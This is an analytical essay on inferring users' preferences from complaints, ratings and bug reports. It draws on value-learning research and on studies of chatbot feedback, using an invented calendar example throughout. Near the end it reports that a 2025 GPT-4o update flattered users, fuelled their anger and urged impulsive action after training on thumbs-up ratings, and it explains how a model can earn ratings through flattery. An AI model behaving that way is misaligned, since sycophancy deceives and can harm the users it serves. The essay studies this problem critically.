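In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged whether AI-written code did what it should rose from 40 per cent to 84 per cent with TiCoder (p < 0.001). The developers also found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small, used short programming exercises, and measured how well people judged code rather than how many issues an agent resolved. An issue in a large codebase could raise far more questions than anyone would want to answer. Agents would also need to choose their questions well, and the models Jin and Fang tested had limited skill at this.

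TiCoder can also miss a mistaken assumption that all the candidate programs share, because it asks the user only about behaviour on which they disagree. If the candidates for the calendar differ over whether a meeting stays at ten in London, TiCoder might ask about that, but if none of them sends a warning when a meeting moves, it won't ask whether anyone needs one.

### Specifications a computer can check

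Lahiri proposes making such questions part of *intent formalization*, his term for automatically translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest specifications are tests, each of which gives the right output for one input. A *contract* covers more cases by stating a condition that must hold whenever a function runs. With a suitable programming language, software can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The most complete specifications are detailed enough for a computer to generate the program from them.

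Lahiri judges a specification by two properties. It is *sound* if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Given a set of inputs with their correct outputs, software can estimate both. It checks that the specification accepts every correct output, then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried.

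In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for the shared elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share items. The automated check found this flaw. The corrected version also requires every shared item to appear in the result.

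The same two properties describe the faults in the coding benchmarks. The Pylint test is an unsound specification because it rejects programs that draw the right diagrams. The weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro are incomplete because they accept unfinished fixes. Better automated checks might have found some of these faults earlier.

Both calculations start from examples whose outputs someone has already approved as correct. Software can check whether a specification agrees with those examples, but not whether the examples are what the user wants. Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and treats this as the central bottleneck. He therefore suggests asking the user questions that each settle as much as possible.

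This would work for the calendar, because people can answer a concrete question without knowing how software handles time zones. The company could send invitees one example: "Your organiser moves from London to New York. Should your ten o'clock meeting in London still start at ten?" If they say yes, the agent has a test it can run. But Lahiri describes a single user, and the calendar has thousands. The consultant could consider the same example from the organiser's side and say no, and the agent would then have two approved tests and no program that could pass both.

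## Inferring preferences from the act of complaining

An invitee who answers a question about an example tells the company what she wants. The calendar's old tickets are less direct evidence, and the thousands of people who never wrote left no text to interpret. But the choice to send a ticket may reveal something that its text doesn't, and the choice not to write may also be informative. The fifth premise is that one can infer people's preferences from such choices. Researchers in value learning have studied when such inference works, and one of their results limits what any method can achieve.

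### From behaviour back to wants

In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and infers a *reward function*, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain it. If someone always walks round a lawn instead of across it, her reward function probably gives walking on grass a negative score. Most methods assume that people always choose the best option, or fail to only because of random slips.

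Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this idea from demonstrations to almost any human reaction. They treat each reaction as a choice, and ask which options the person had and what each would have led to. For example, someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing. The robot can conclude that she preferred its stopping to whatever it was about to do. The chance that a person picks option *c* is

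P(c) = e^(β × v(c)) ÷ the sum of e^(β × v) over all the options,

where *v(c)* is the value to her of what the option leads to, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always chooses the best. In between, the odds of an option rise exponentially with its value. When β is 1, one extra unit of value multiplies an option's odds against any other by about 2.7.

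The formula is convenient, but it also has a theoretical justification. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice would fit this description. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula gives the pattern with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses.

Complaints resemble what Jeon and colleagues call punishment. Earlier experiments found that people punish a robot when it does worse than they expected, so Jeon and colleagues model a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. The observer sees only the actual behaviour, so if a complaint names no alternative, the observer does not know what behaviour the person expected.

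### Four options for an annoyed user

Jeon and colleagues note that the model can include a person's effort, though they do not discuss complaints. In an invented example, an invitee whose meeting has moved can stay silent, complain, find a workaround such as a note on her desk, or switch to another calendar. The values below are each option's benefit to her minus its effort, relative to staying silent, with β set to 1.

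| Option | Value if she minds | Chance | Value if she doesn't mind | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 11.4% | 0 | 87.4% |
| Complain | −1 | 4.2% | −5 | 0.6% |
| Find a workaround | 2 | 83.9% | −2 | 11.8% |
| Leave | −3 | 0.6% | −6 | 0.2% |

A complaint is decent evidence that somebody minds, because it is about seven times as likely to come from somebody who minds as from somebody who doesn't. Silence is very weak evidence that somebody doesn't mind, because 96 per cent of people who mind don't complain.

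Now suppose the company adds two pages to its support form, so that complaining takes two more units of effort. The chance that someone who minds will complain falls from 4.2 to 0.6 per cent, though she minds as much as before. If the form stays short but no workaround exists, the chance rises to 26 per cent. An analyst who left the workaround off the list of options would badly misjudge what a small number of complaints means. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk in general, since an observer has to guess the options when nobody shows the person a list of them.

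How a person chooses to react can also carry information. In one simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. When every correction still led through lava, a robot that took the rejected corrections into account learned more from being switched off than one that ignored them. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, the robot that treated the choice as informative ended up with seriously distorted beliefs.

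A user who sends a ticket instead of dragging the meeting back to ten may likewise be showing that dragging it isn't good enough, or she may not know that she can drag it. In the survey of feedback habits, nearly half of respondents had not realised that an app review could lead to improvements, so an analyst should hesitate to assume that a user chose her channel deliberately.

### A thousand silent users

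Suppose 1,000 people have had a meeting moved and none has complained. One hypothesis is that everyone minds, and another is that nobody does. If people who don't mind never complain, the second hypothesis predicts the silence with certainty. If each person who minds complains independently with probability *p*, the first predicts it with probability

(1 − p)^1000.

This is also the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the silence changes the odds of "everyone minds" against "nobody minds". The table's last column assumes the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand.

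| Chance that someone who minds complains | Likelihood ratio | Chance that everyone minds, after the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | Practically zero |
| 1% | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 48% |

At a 10 per cent complaint rate, silence almost rules out the idea that everyone minds, but at 0.1 per cent it should only reduce the probability from one in two to about one in four. The silence is the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the assumed rate, which the company has to get from other evidence, such as estimated reporting rates for a similar fault.

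Uncertainty about the complaint rate does not cancel out when averaged. If an analyst thinks 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely, the ratio is about 0.18, and almost all of that comes from the lower rate. An analyst who still believes that everyone minds must then conclude that people hardly ever complain, so the silence is as much evidence about people's habits as about their wishes.

The calculation also assumes that people decide independently whether to complain. If the support form was broken, or a colleague had already announced that the company knew about the problem, silence from a thousand people is little more evidence than silence from one.

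### Wants and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

The reward-rational model allows for random slips, but people also err systematically. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), existing reward-learning methods mix biases, beliefs and passing moods into the preferences they infer. Such a method might infer that people like clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

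The natural remedy is to infer people's errors along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether behaviour alone makes this possible. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's *policy* π, meaning what she would do in every situation:

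p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, so watching for longer can't add anything. Even then, the observer can't rule out any reward function *R* as an account of what the person wants, because there is always a planner that ignores *R* and produces π.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

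- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds every time.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations adds very little to a description of her behaviour. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour has to contain that description in some form, so none can be much shorter. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with examples and call it a conjecture.

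Their most troubling result doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can reverse both halves of a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical, and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what somebody wants from its reverse. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could build the answer into the language by making the sensible explanation a single character.

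A simple theory could still predict people's behaviour very well. The company's difficulty is that two explanations with identical predictions can require opposite programs.

In a hypothetical case, the organiser who moved to New York sends a ticket saying, "My planning meeting has been at the wrong time since I moved." Two explanations fit everything she did.

| What she did | If she wants ten o'clock in London | If she wants ten o'clock in New York |
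|---|---|---|
| Sent no ticket while she lived in London | The meeting was at ten | The meeting was at ten |
| Sent a ticket after she moved | The calendar had moved the meeting to 15:00 in London | The calendar had done what she wanted, but she saw 15:00 on a London colleague's screen and took it for her own time |
| Stopped writing when support replied that the calendar worked as designed | She gave up | She looked again and noticed her mistake |

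Under the explanation in the middle column, she understands what the calendar does and dislikes it, so the calendar needs a rule that keeps the meeting at ten in London. Under the one in the right-hand column, she likes what the calendar does but has misread it, so the rule should stay the same, though perhaps the screen should be clearer.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Most people would choose between these explanations without seeing a deep problem. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and that their judgements often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and hope that a program given a few minimal ones could infer the rest from enough data.

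*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers an agent's preferences jointly with its false beliefs and particular biases, from a sequence of actions in a simple grid world. A few actions often weren't enough to identify one set of preferences. Human judges also noticed this ambiguity, and the model captured the range of explanations they gave.

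A person's systematic errors can even make her preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows what the errors are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person steers away from a hole whatever she wants, so her behaviour reveals nothing about which of two prizes she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so the observer learns which one she prefers. Similarly, someone who wrongly believes that support desks fix everything will report small annoyances, so her tickets reveal more about her preferences than the silence of a realist who has given up.

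A modest assumption about the organiser's ticket would be that people usually read the time correctly. Suppose both preferences were equally likely beforehand, and anyone who believes the meeting is at the wrong time is equally likely to write. The chance that she wants ten o'clock in London then equals the rate at which organisers read the time correctly, whether that is 90 per cent or 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, her ticket is no evidence either way.

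This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the company can test the assumption. It could show fifty organisers the screen and ask them when the meeting starts. It could also look for complaints from people who are less likely to be mistaken. An invitee who joined at ten and found nobody there has not misread a time zone, and we can explain her complaint by assuming only that people who book time for a meeting want to attend it.

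Collecting more tickets is a poorer test. Forty similar tickets would settle the matter if each sender's mistakes were independent, but a single confusing screen could mislead all forty senders.

Modest assumptions therefore seem enough to rule out perverse explanations, such as that the user wants to miss her meetings and keeps failing. They work poorly when both explanations are ordinary, which is when the company most needs help. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that cultures differ on what counts as rational, and that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. An assumption that seems obvious to everyone at the company may be wrong about its users, and a wrong model of people can lead to bad decisions made with high confidence.

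### Old fixes and the cases their authors had in mind

The record also contains instructions and fixes, which look like firmer evidence than complaints because in them developers stated or built what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that these too are only observations, and that a reader should interpret them in their original context.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only lawns and paths in mind, but the robot later meets lava, which her reward function doesn't mention. A robot that took the function literally might drive straight into the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot instead infers which true goals could have led Alice to write that function. It assumes that she was likely to choose a function if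 it produced good behaviour in the places she was thinking of. A function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so what she wrote is no evidence about which of the two she would have wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. Alice's map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps. Their robot worked out a range of goals consistent with her instruction and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the instruction literally, even in versions where no sensor reading directly identified lava. Both robots did worse when a program had first sorted all terrain into the three familiar types.

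We can read old decisions about the calendar in the same way. Suppose, before the first release, testers complained that ten o'clock meetings jumped to eleven when the clocks changed in March, and a developer fixed it. Later a whole team moved from London to New York, and a developer confirmed in a ticket that their meeting should take place at ten in New York. The table compares four rules with these two decisions.

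| Rule | Fits the clock-change fix | Fits the decision about the whole team | London time of the meeting when only the organiser moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same hour in universal time | No | No | 10:00 in winter |
| Keep the hour where the organiser created the meeting | Yes | No | 10:00 |
| Follow the organiser's clock | Yes | Yes | 15:00 |
| Follow the clock that most participants use | Yes | Yes | 10:00 |

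The clock-change fix excludes one rule, and the decision about the team excludes another. Combining the two follows *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which treats reward functions designed for separate environments as separate observations of one underlying goal. But the two remaining rules give different results for an organiser who moves alone, a case neither developer was thinking of. A coding agent that found "follow the organiser's clock" in the code, and saw that it matched both decisions, would have no grounds for extending it to the organiser in New York.

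Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a cautious robot, which avoids everything its designer didn't foresee, will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that a better use of its uncertainty will be asking the designer follow-up questions. Their model can also lead a reader to interpret general principles too narrowly. A developer who wrote "never delete a user's data" probably meant the rule to cover cases she hadn't imagined, not just that week's bug.

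### Features that nobody complained about

A rewrite can also break things that no ticket mentions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) look for evidence of such unstated wishes in how people leave their surroundings. In their example, a robot has been told to reach a purple door, but nobody has told it to spare the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care.

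For each candidate reward function, the method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the state the robot sees, then selects the function with the largest total. In the simulated room, the robot avoided the vase. In other simulations, it learned to collect apples because some were already in a basket, and it learned to put a battery in a toy train.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a reason to go near it, so the robot could infer nothing from the vase being intact, and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the histories it then considered took her past the vase. Shah and colleagues also describe a preference that the method would not infer from any amount of observation. People want the air to contain oxygen, but their actions didn't put it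 there.

A feature may have drawn no complaints because developers protected it, because nobody changed the code around it, or because something outside the company maintains it. Suppose developers who didn't care about the calendar's reminders would accidentally break them in 5 per cent of releases that changed the surrounding code, while developers who cared never would. If the reminders have survived 60 such releases, the odds that somebody was protecting them rise by a factor of about 22, since 0.95^60 is 0.046. If no release touched that code, the factor is 1. An old export button in a forgotten menu may have survived for that reason, so its survival isn't evidence that anyone cares about it. Everyone depends on the accuracy of the calendar's clock, but if an outside time service maintains it, nobody at the company has ever had to defend it.

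This evidence concerns the people who could change the software. That the reminders survived 60 releases suggests that developers valued them, and perhaps that they expected complaints if the reminders broke. The time-zone rule has also survived, but everyone who built that part has left, so its survival may mean only that nobody dared to change it. Users' actions can also be evidence of their preferences. If the logs showed that most organisers who relocated abroad had moved their meetings back to the old London hour, their calendars would reveal what they wanted even if nobody had filed a ticket.

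Shah and colleagues tested their method in tiny simulations and gave it a list of the relevant features and full knowledge of how the world works. The method also tends to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with any request for change. They balanced the two with an adjustable weight, but suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask.

### Feedback in conversations with chatbots

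Conversations with language models provide a practical test of the fifth premise, because users often object to an answer in their next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied the public collections LMSYS, whose users were mostly comparing models, and WildChat, whose users got free access in return for their logs. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and in later turns more than half contained feedback on the previous answer. Little of it was praise. Users repeated or rephrased the request, pointed out an error with or without correcting it, or asked for something missing.

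To measure how useful the objections were, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, once from the original request alone and once using the user's objection as well. A separate model trained to predict human preferences then compared the two versions. In the LMSYS data, it chose the version based on feedback 48 per cent of the time when given the objection, which is no better than chance, and 19 per cent of the time when given only the original request.

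They then trained two small models on each type of rewritten answer and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
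| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped in three of the four comparisons on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest one reason is that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. Errors in finding the feedback may also have contributed, since their automatic detector had a recall of 0.36 and a precision of 0.61 on the fully labelled conversations.

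Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users congratulating a model for not refusing an improper request. Anyone who treats praise as a sign of good behaviour would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from these cases.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to be useful. They took 500 difficult questions with good answers and had a model insert four kinds of error into the answers, such as a reversed condition in code, producing 2,000 answers with known faults. Two models then tried to improve these answers, either without feedback or with feedback of varying detail. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the models repaired the fault.

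| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even a bare objection helped, which suggests that a ticket reading only "STOP MOVING MY MEETINGS" could be useful. Detailed objections helped much more, and the weaker model gained most. However, the planted faults had objectively correct repairs, whereas people disagree about how the calendar should behave.

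Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Gemini resolved 89 per cent of the issues with the feedback and 70 per cent without it, while Qwen resolved 53 per cent with it and 26 per cent without. These figures are less reliable because they depend on a model's classification of each issue as resolved or unresolved. The model's classifications agreed well with a human's on the planted errors (0.81 on a chance-corrected scale) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

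Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame automated judges for earlier studies' failure to find that feedback helps. They selected cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which version was better. For Gemini's answers, the judge picked the fixed version in 54.6 per cent of the cases with planted errors but only 34 per cent of the real ones. Versions written without feedback more often improved the style and left the error in place, and the judge seems to have favoured the better style.

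The judge, though, saw only the user's original question, not the objection. A competent judge should still have noticed a planted error. In a real conversation, however, the objection may have contained something about the user's needs that the question left out. In that case, no judge could have known which answer was better. This supports the researchers' view that feedback contains information the models lack, but it makes the judge's failure look less like a bias.

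The two studies are also partly compatible. The 19 per cent figure from Liu and colleagues may reflect missing information, since the judge wasn't shown the objection, whereas the judge behind their 48 per cent figure was. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models, so the losses on WildBench are so far the more direct evidence. Feedback appears to be good for repairing the answer it refers to, but much less reliable as a guide to other answers.

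Some of the unreliability comes from feedback meant only for the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether each negative comment contained a lesson for all future users who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9 per cent did. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, which is a fair objection but no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. A person who checked 165 of the model's judgements found 86.1 per cent correct. Bug reports may differ from chat, but an analyst who turned every objection here into a general requirement would have been wrong roughly half the time. The consultant's ten o'clock call could easily be a similar case.

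### When ratings and complaints disagreed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

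User ratings contributed to the change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models and "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the new signal from ratings weakened the influence of other training signals. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users in comparison trials liked it. It withdrew the update after users complained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

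Users' ratings and complaints contradicted each other. Under the reward-rational model, they were choices between different things. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button is reacting to one answer seconds after reading it, and compliments are pleasant, while someone who complains about the model's tone is judging its behaviour over many conversations. Correcting for people who pressed neither button would not have revealed the problem, because the company had misinterpreted what a thumbs-up meant. Training on the ratings also averages over users who disagree with each other.

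The update also shows that acting on such signals can make them unreliable. A thumbs-up is evidence of a good answer until training rewards the thumbs-up itself, because a model can then earn more of them by flattery. Complaint counts can be gamed in the same way. If the calendar company judged its rewrite by the number of tickets, it could add two pages to the support form and, on the figures in the invented example, eliminate six in seven complaints without moving any meetings back to ten.

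## Combining conflicting wants into one specification

Even if the calendar company avoided all these traps and learned exactly what each user wants, it would still have to write one rule for people who want different things. The sixth premise is that there is an acceptable way to combine their wants. Complaint records contain many attempts to do this, because users and developers argue in them about how software should behave until somebody ends the argument.

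### How arguments in bug reports end

For a later study, *Design, discussion, and dissent in open bug reports*, Ko and Chilana (2011) read 100 contentious reports about Firefox, the Linux kernel and Facebook's programming interface. To find arguments, they ranked reports by how often people used words such as "I", "you" and "IMHO", and sampled from the top 300. They didn't rank by length because long reports may consist mostly of error logs. The 100 reports came to about a million words.

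Many of the disputes were about conflicts between the original design and uses its developers had not expected. People reached agreement more easily when they could measure the quality they were arguing about. Somebody with authority had to settle disputes about values. Ko and Chilana found that participants relied heavily on anecdote, speculation and generalisation because they had little to measure. The tracker's layout made this worse, because a proposal and the criticism of it could be hundreds of comments apart.

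In 63 per cent of the reports, developers considered few alternatives, quickly agreed on what the software should do, and then discussed the code. In 19 per cent, users and developers put forward competing ideas without converging. Developers ended about a third of those discussions by announcing a decision, and the rest stopped when some other change made the question irrelevant. In the remaining 18 per cent, the discussion converged, typically because developers vetoed the proposed change, and they rarely gave a reason. One commenter concluded, "Personal opinions of those who have power to fix this prevail, by definition."

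An exchange in Mozilla's tracker has most of these features. A user objected to how the project used the word "Linux". A developer closed the report as WONTFIX, generalising that most open-source projects used the word in the same way and adding that "We really cannot spend cycles on philosophical debates". The user then appealed to the project's original purpose, replying that Mozilla itself had been born from a philosophy of freedom for its users. The developer's view prevailed because he could close the report.

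### Who can close a report

In open-source projects, maintainers usually have this power, and some users resent it. In a report to KDE (2019), which makes a desktop environment for Linux, a user complained that a program's developer kept changing the status of an earlier report. The user wanted the status to remain "exclusively under the control of the report author", which would mean that a developer could never refuse a request.

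In a company, a product manager often decides, and a customer with a contract may be able to insist on behaviour that other users dislike. If the calendar's largest customer had negotiated a clause about head-office time, it could outweigh all forty complaints without appearing in the tracker.

Some refusals leave little room for judgement, such as those for faults in another project's software. But *Deciphering WONTFIX* (2025), a study of rejected GitHub issues, attributes 35 per cent of rejections to matters that maintainers control: the issue already had a workaround (14 per cent), maintainers considered it infeasible or not worth the added complexity (11 per cent), or it did not interest them (9 per cent). A workaround that satisfies a maintainer may still take a user ten minutes a day.

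The people who decide may not have read the arguments. A participant on a LibreOffice (2023) mailing list wrote that members of the project's design committee often skimmed a report's page, read only the first comment or did not read it at all. That is one person's account, made during a quarrel about procedure. The reasons for ending a discussion can also be hard to find. *How heated is it?* (2022) examined 205 GitHub issues that maintainers had locked as too heated. In 34 per cent of them, the maintainers gave no explicit reason and the discussion did not make one clear. In another 8 per cent, the team had decided not to address the issue.

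Closing a report settles whose view counts but does not persuade those who disagreed. *Won't We Fix this Issue?* (2019) found that issues marked "wontfix" took an average of 153 days to close, and that people went on discussing them long afterwards.

### What pooled comparisons leave out

The company could give everyone an equal say instead of leaving the decision to whoever can close a report. It might show users pairs of possible rules, ask which they prefer, and train a model on the answers, much as AI companies train chatbots on people's comparisons of two replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a model learns when people differ in ways that the data omit. The paper calls this missing information *hidden context*, which can be the identity of the person choosing, her circumstances or the standard she had in mind.

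They proved that the model then ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An option's Borda count is, up to a rescaling that doesn't change the ranking,

the average, over all the other options, of the share of people who prefer it to that option.

The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and the standard training method, which models choices with the same exponential formula as the reward-rational model.

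Suppose that sixty users slightly prefer rule A and forty strongly prefer rule B.

| | Benefit to each of the sixty | Benefit to each of the forty | Average benefit | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Rule B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% |

Comparisons favour A, but B's average benefit is more than six times A's. If B were worth only 1.1 to each of the forty, people would make the same choices, but B's average benefit would fall to 0.44 and A would be better on both measures. A comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

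One example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. A model trained on the users' pooled preferences learns to leave the grant out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but could leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

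Pooled comparisons rank options by average benefit under some conditions, such as when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. This condition is plausible when the differences come from haste or mood, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where one option matters enormously to one group.

The Borda count agrees with a majority vote when there are two options, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the calendar company adds a third rule, under which meetings follow the organiser's clock after a week's delay. Everyone prefers the rule that follows her clock immediately.

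| Rule | Rank among the sixty | Rank among the forty | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the London hour | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Follow the organiser at once | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Follow the organiser after a week | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The London hour beats each of the other rules by 60 to 40, but following the organiser at once has the highest Borda count, because all 100 people prefer it to the delayed version. If the company removed the delayed version, which is nobody's first choice, the London hour would have the highest Borda count. So whoever chooses the options can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

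The sixty could also change the result by pretending to prefer the delayed rule to the immediate one. The count for following the organiser at once would then fall to 0.4, and the London hour would win with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have this incentive to misreport their preferences when they know how a company will use their answers.

### When the volume of complaints measures strength of feeling

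Complaints can carry some of the information that comparisons lose, because people who care more are more likely to write. In the two-rule example, suppose the company announces that it will choose between A and B. Each of the sixty has a 1 per cent chance of complaining about losing A, and each of the forty has a 10 per cent chance of complaining about losing B. The expected number of complaints is 0.6 for A and 4 for B, so about 87 per cent of the expected complaints favour B. Rule B also accounts for 87 per cent of the total benefit on offer (400 ÷ 460), so in this case the number of complaints reflects what is at stake better than the number of people on each side.

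The match is exact only because the example assumes that people who care ten times as much are ten times as likely to complain. That ratio may not hold. In the reward-rational model, if all nine extra units of value carried over into the value of complaining, they would multiply the odds of complaining by about 8,000. Complaint volume would then greatly exaggerate the difference in how much people care.

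The method also works only if complaining takes everyone about the same effort. Suppose instead that all 100 users care equally, but the forty already have tracker accounts and the sixty would have to create them. If this alone makes the forty ten times as likely to write, 87 per cent of complaints again favour B, although A now has the greater total benefit, by 60 to 40. The company can't tell from the complaints alone which of these situations it is in.

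The surveys of feedback habits suggest that giving feedback is harder for some users than for others, and developers are responsible for part of the difficulty. In 2002 the KDE project replaced its single reporting form with a five-page one, and a user later filed a report calling the process "a pain". According to *Bug Tracking Systems as Public Spheres*, a developer closed that report as WONTFIX, explaining that without the longer form the project would be overwhelmed by duplicates. He may well have been right, but the form is easier for someone who has filled it in many times. Language is another obstacle. *Deciphering WONTFIX* puts 7 per cent of rejected issues in a category for non-English text, and maintainers often closed these immediately.

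Making complaints effortless would not solve the problem. If every user answered a one-click poll, 60 per cent would choose A, and the company would again know only how many users preferred each option, not how strongly. The volume of complaints measures strength of feeling only when complaining takes effort, and measures it fairly only when the effort is similar for everyone.

### The protests over GPT-4o

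OpenAI faced this problem on a much larger scale when it withdrew GPT-4o, whose flattering update it had reversed in April 2025. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days.

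One protest on Reddit, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, received 10,000 upvotes. Its author wrote that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and "wasn't just a tool for me". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts on X from nine days that August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described dependence on it for work or similar tasks. One person called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

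The posts came from only 381 accounts. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the day after the launch by promising to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". A few days later he added that the company would give plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered settings for warmth and tone in response to the earlier feedback. Estimates of the number of people affected vary widely. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*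 applied the percentage to 800 million weekly users, which would give 800,000.

The percentage is also a poor measure of how many people wanted to keep the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, so most of the people in the denominator could not choose it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model during emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked.

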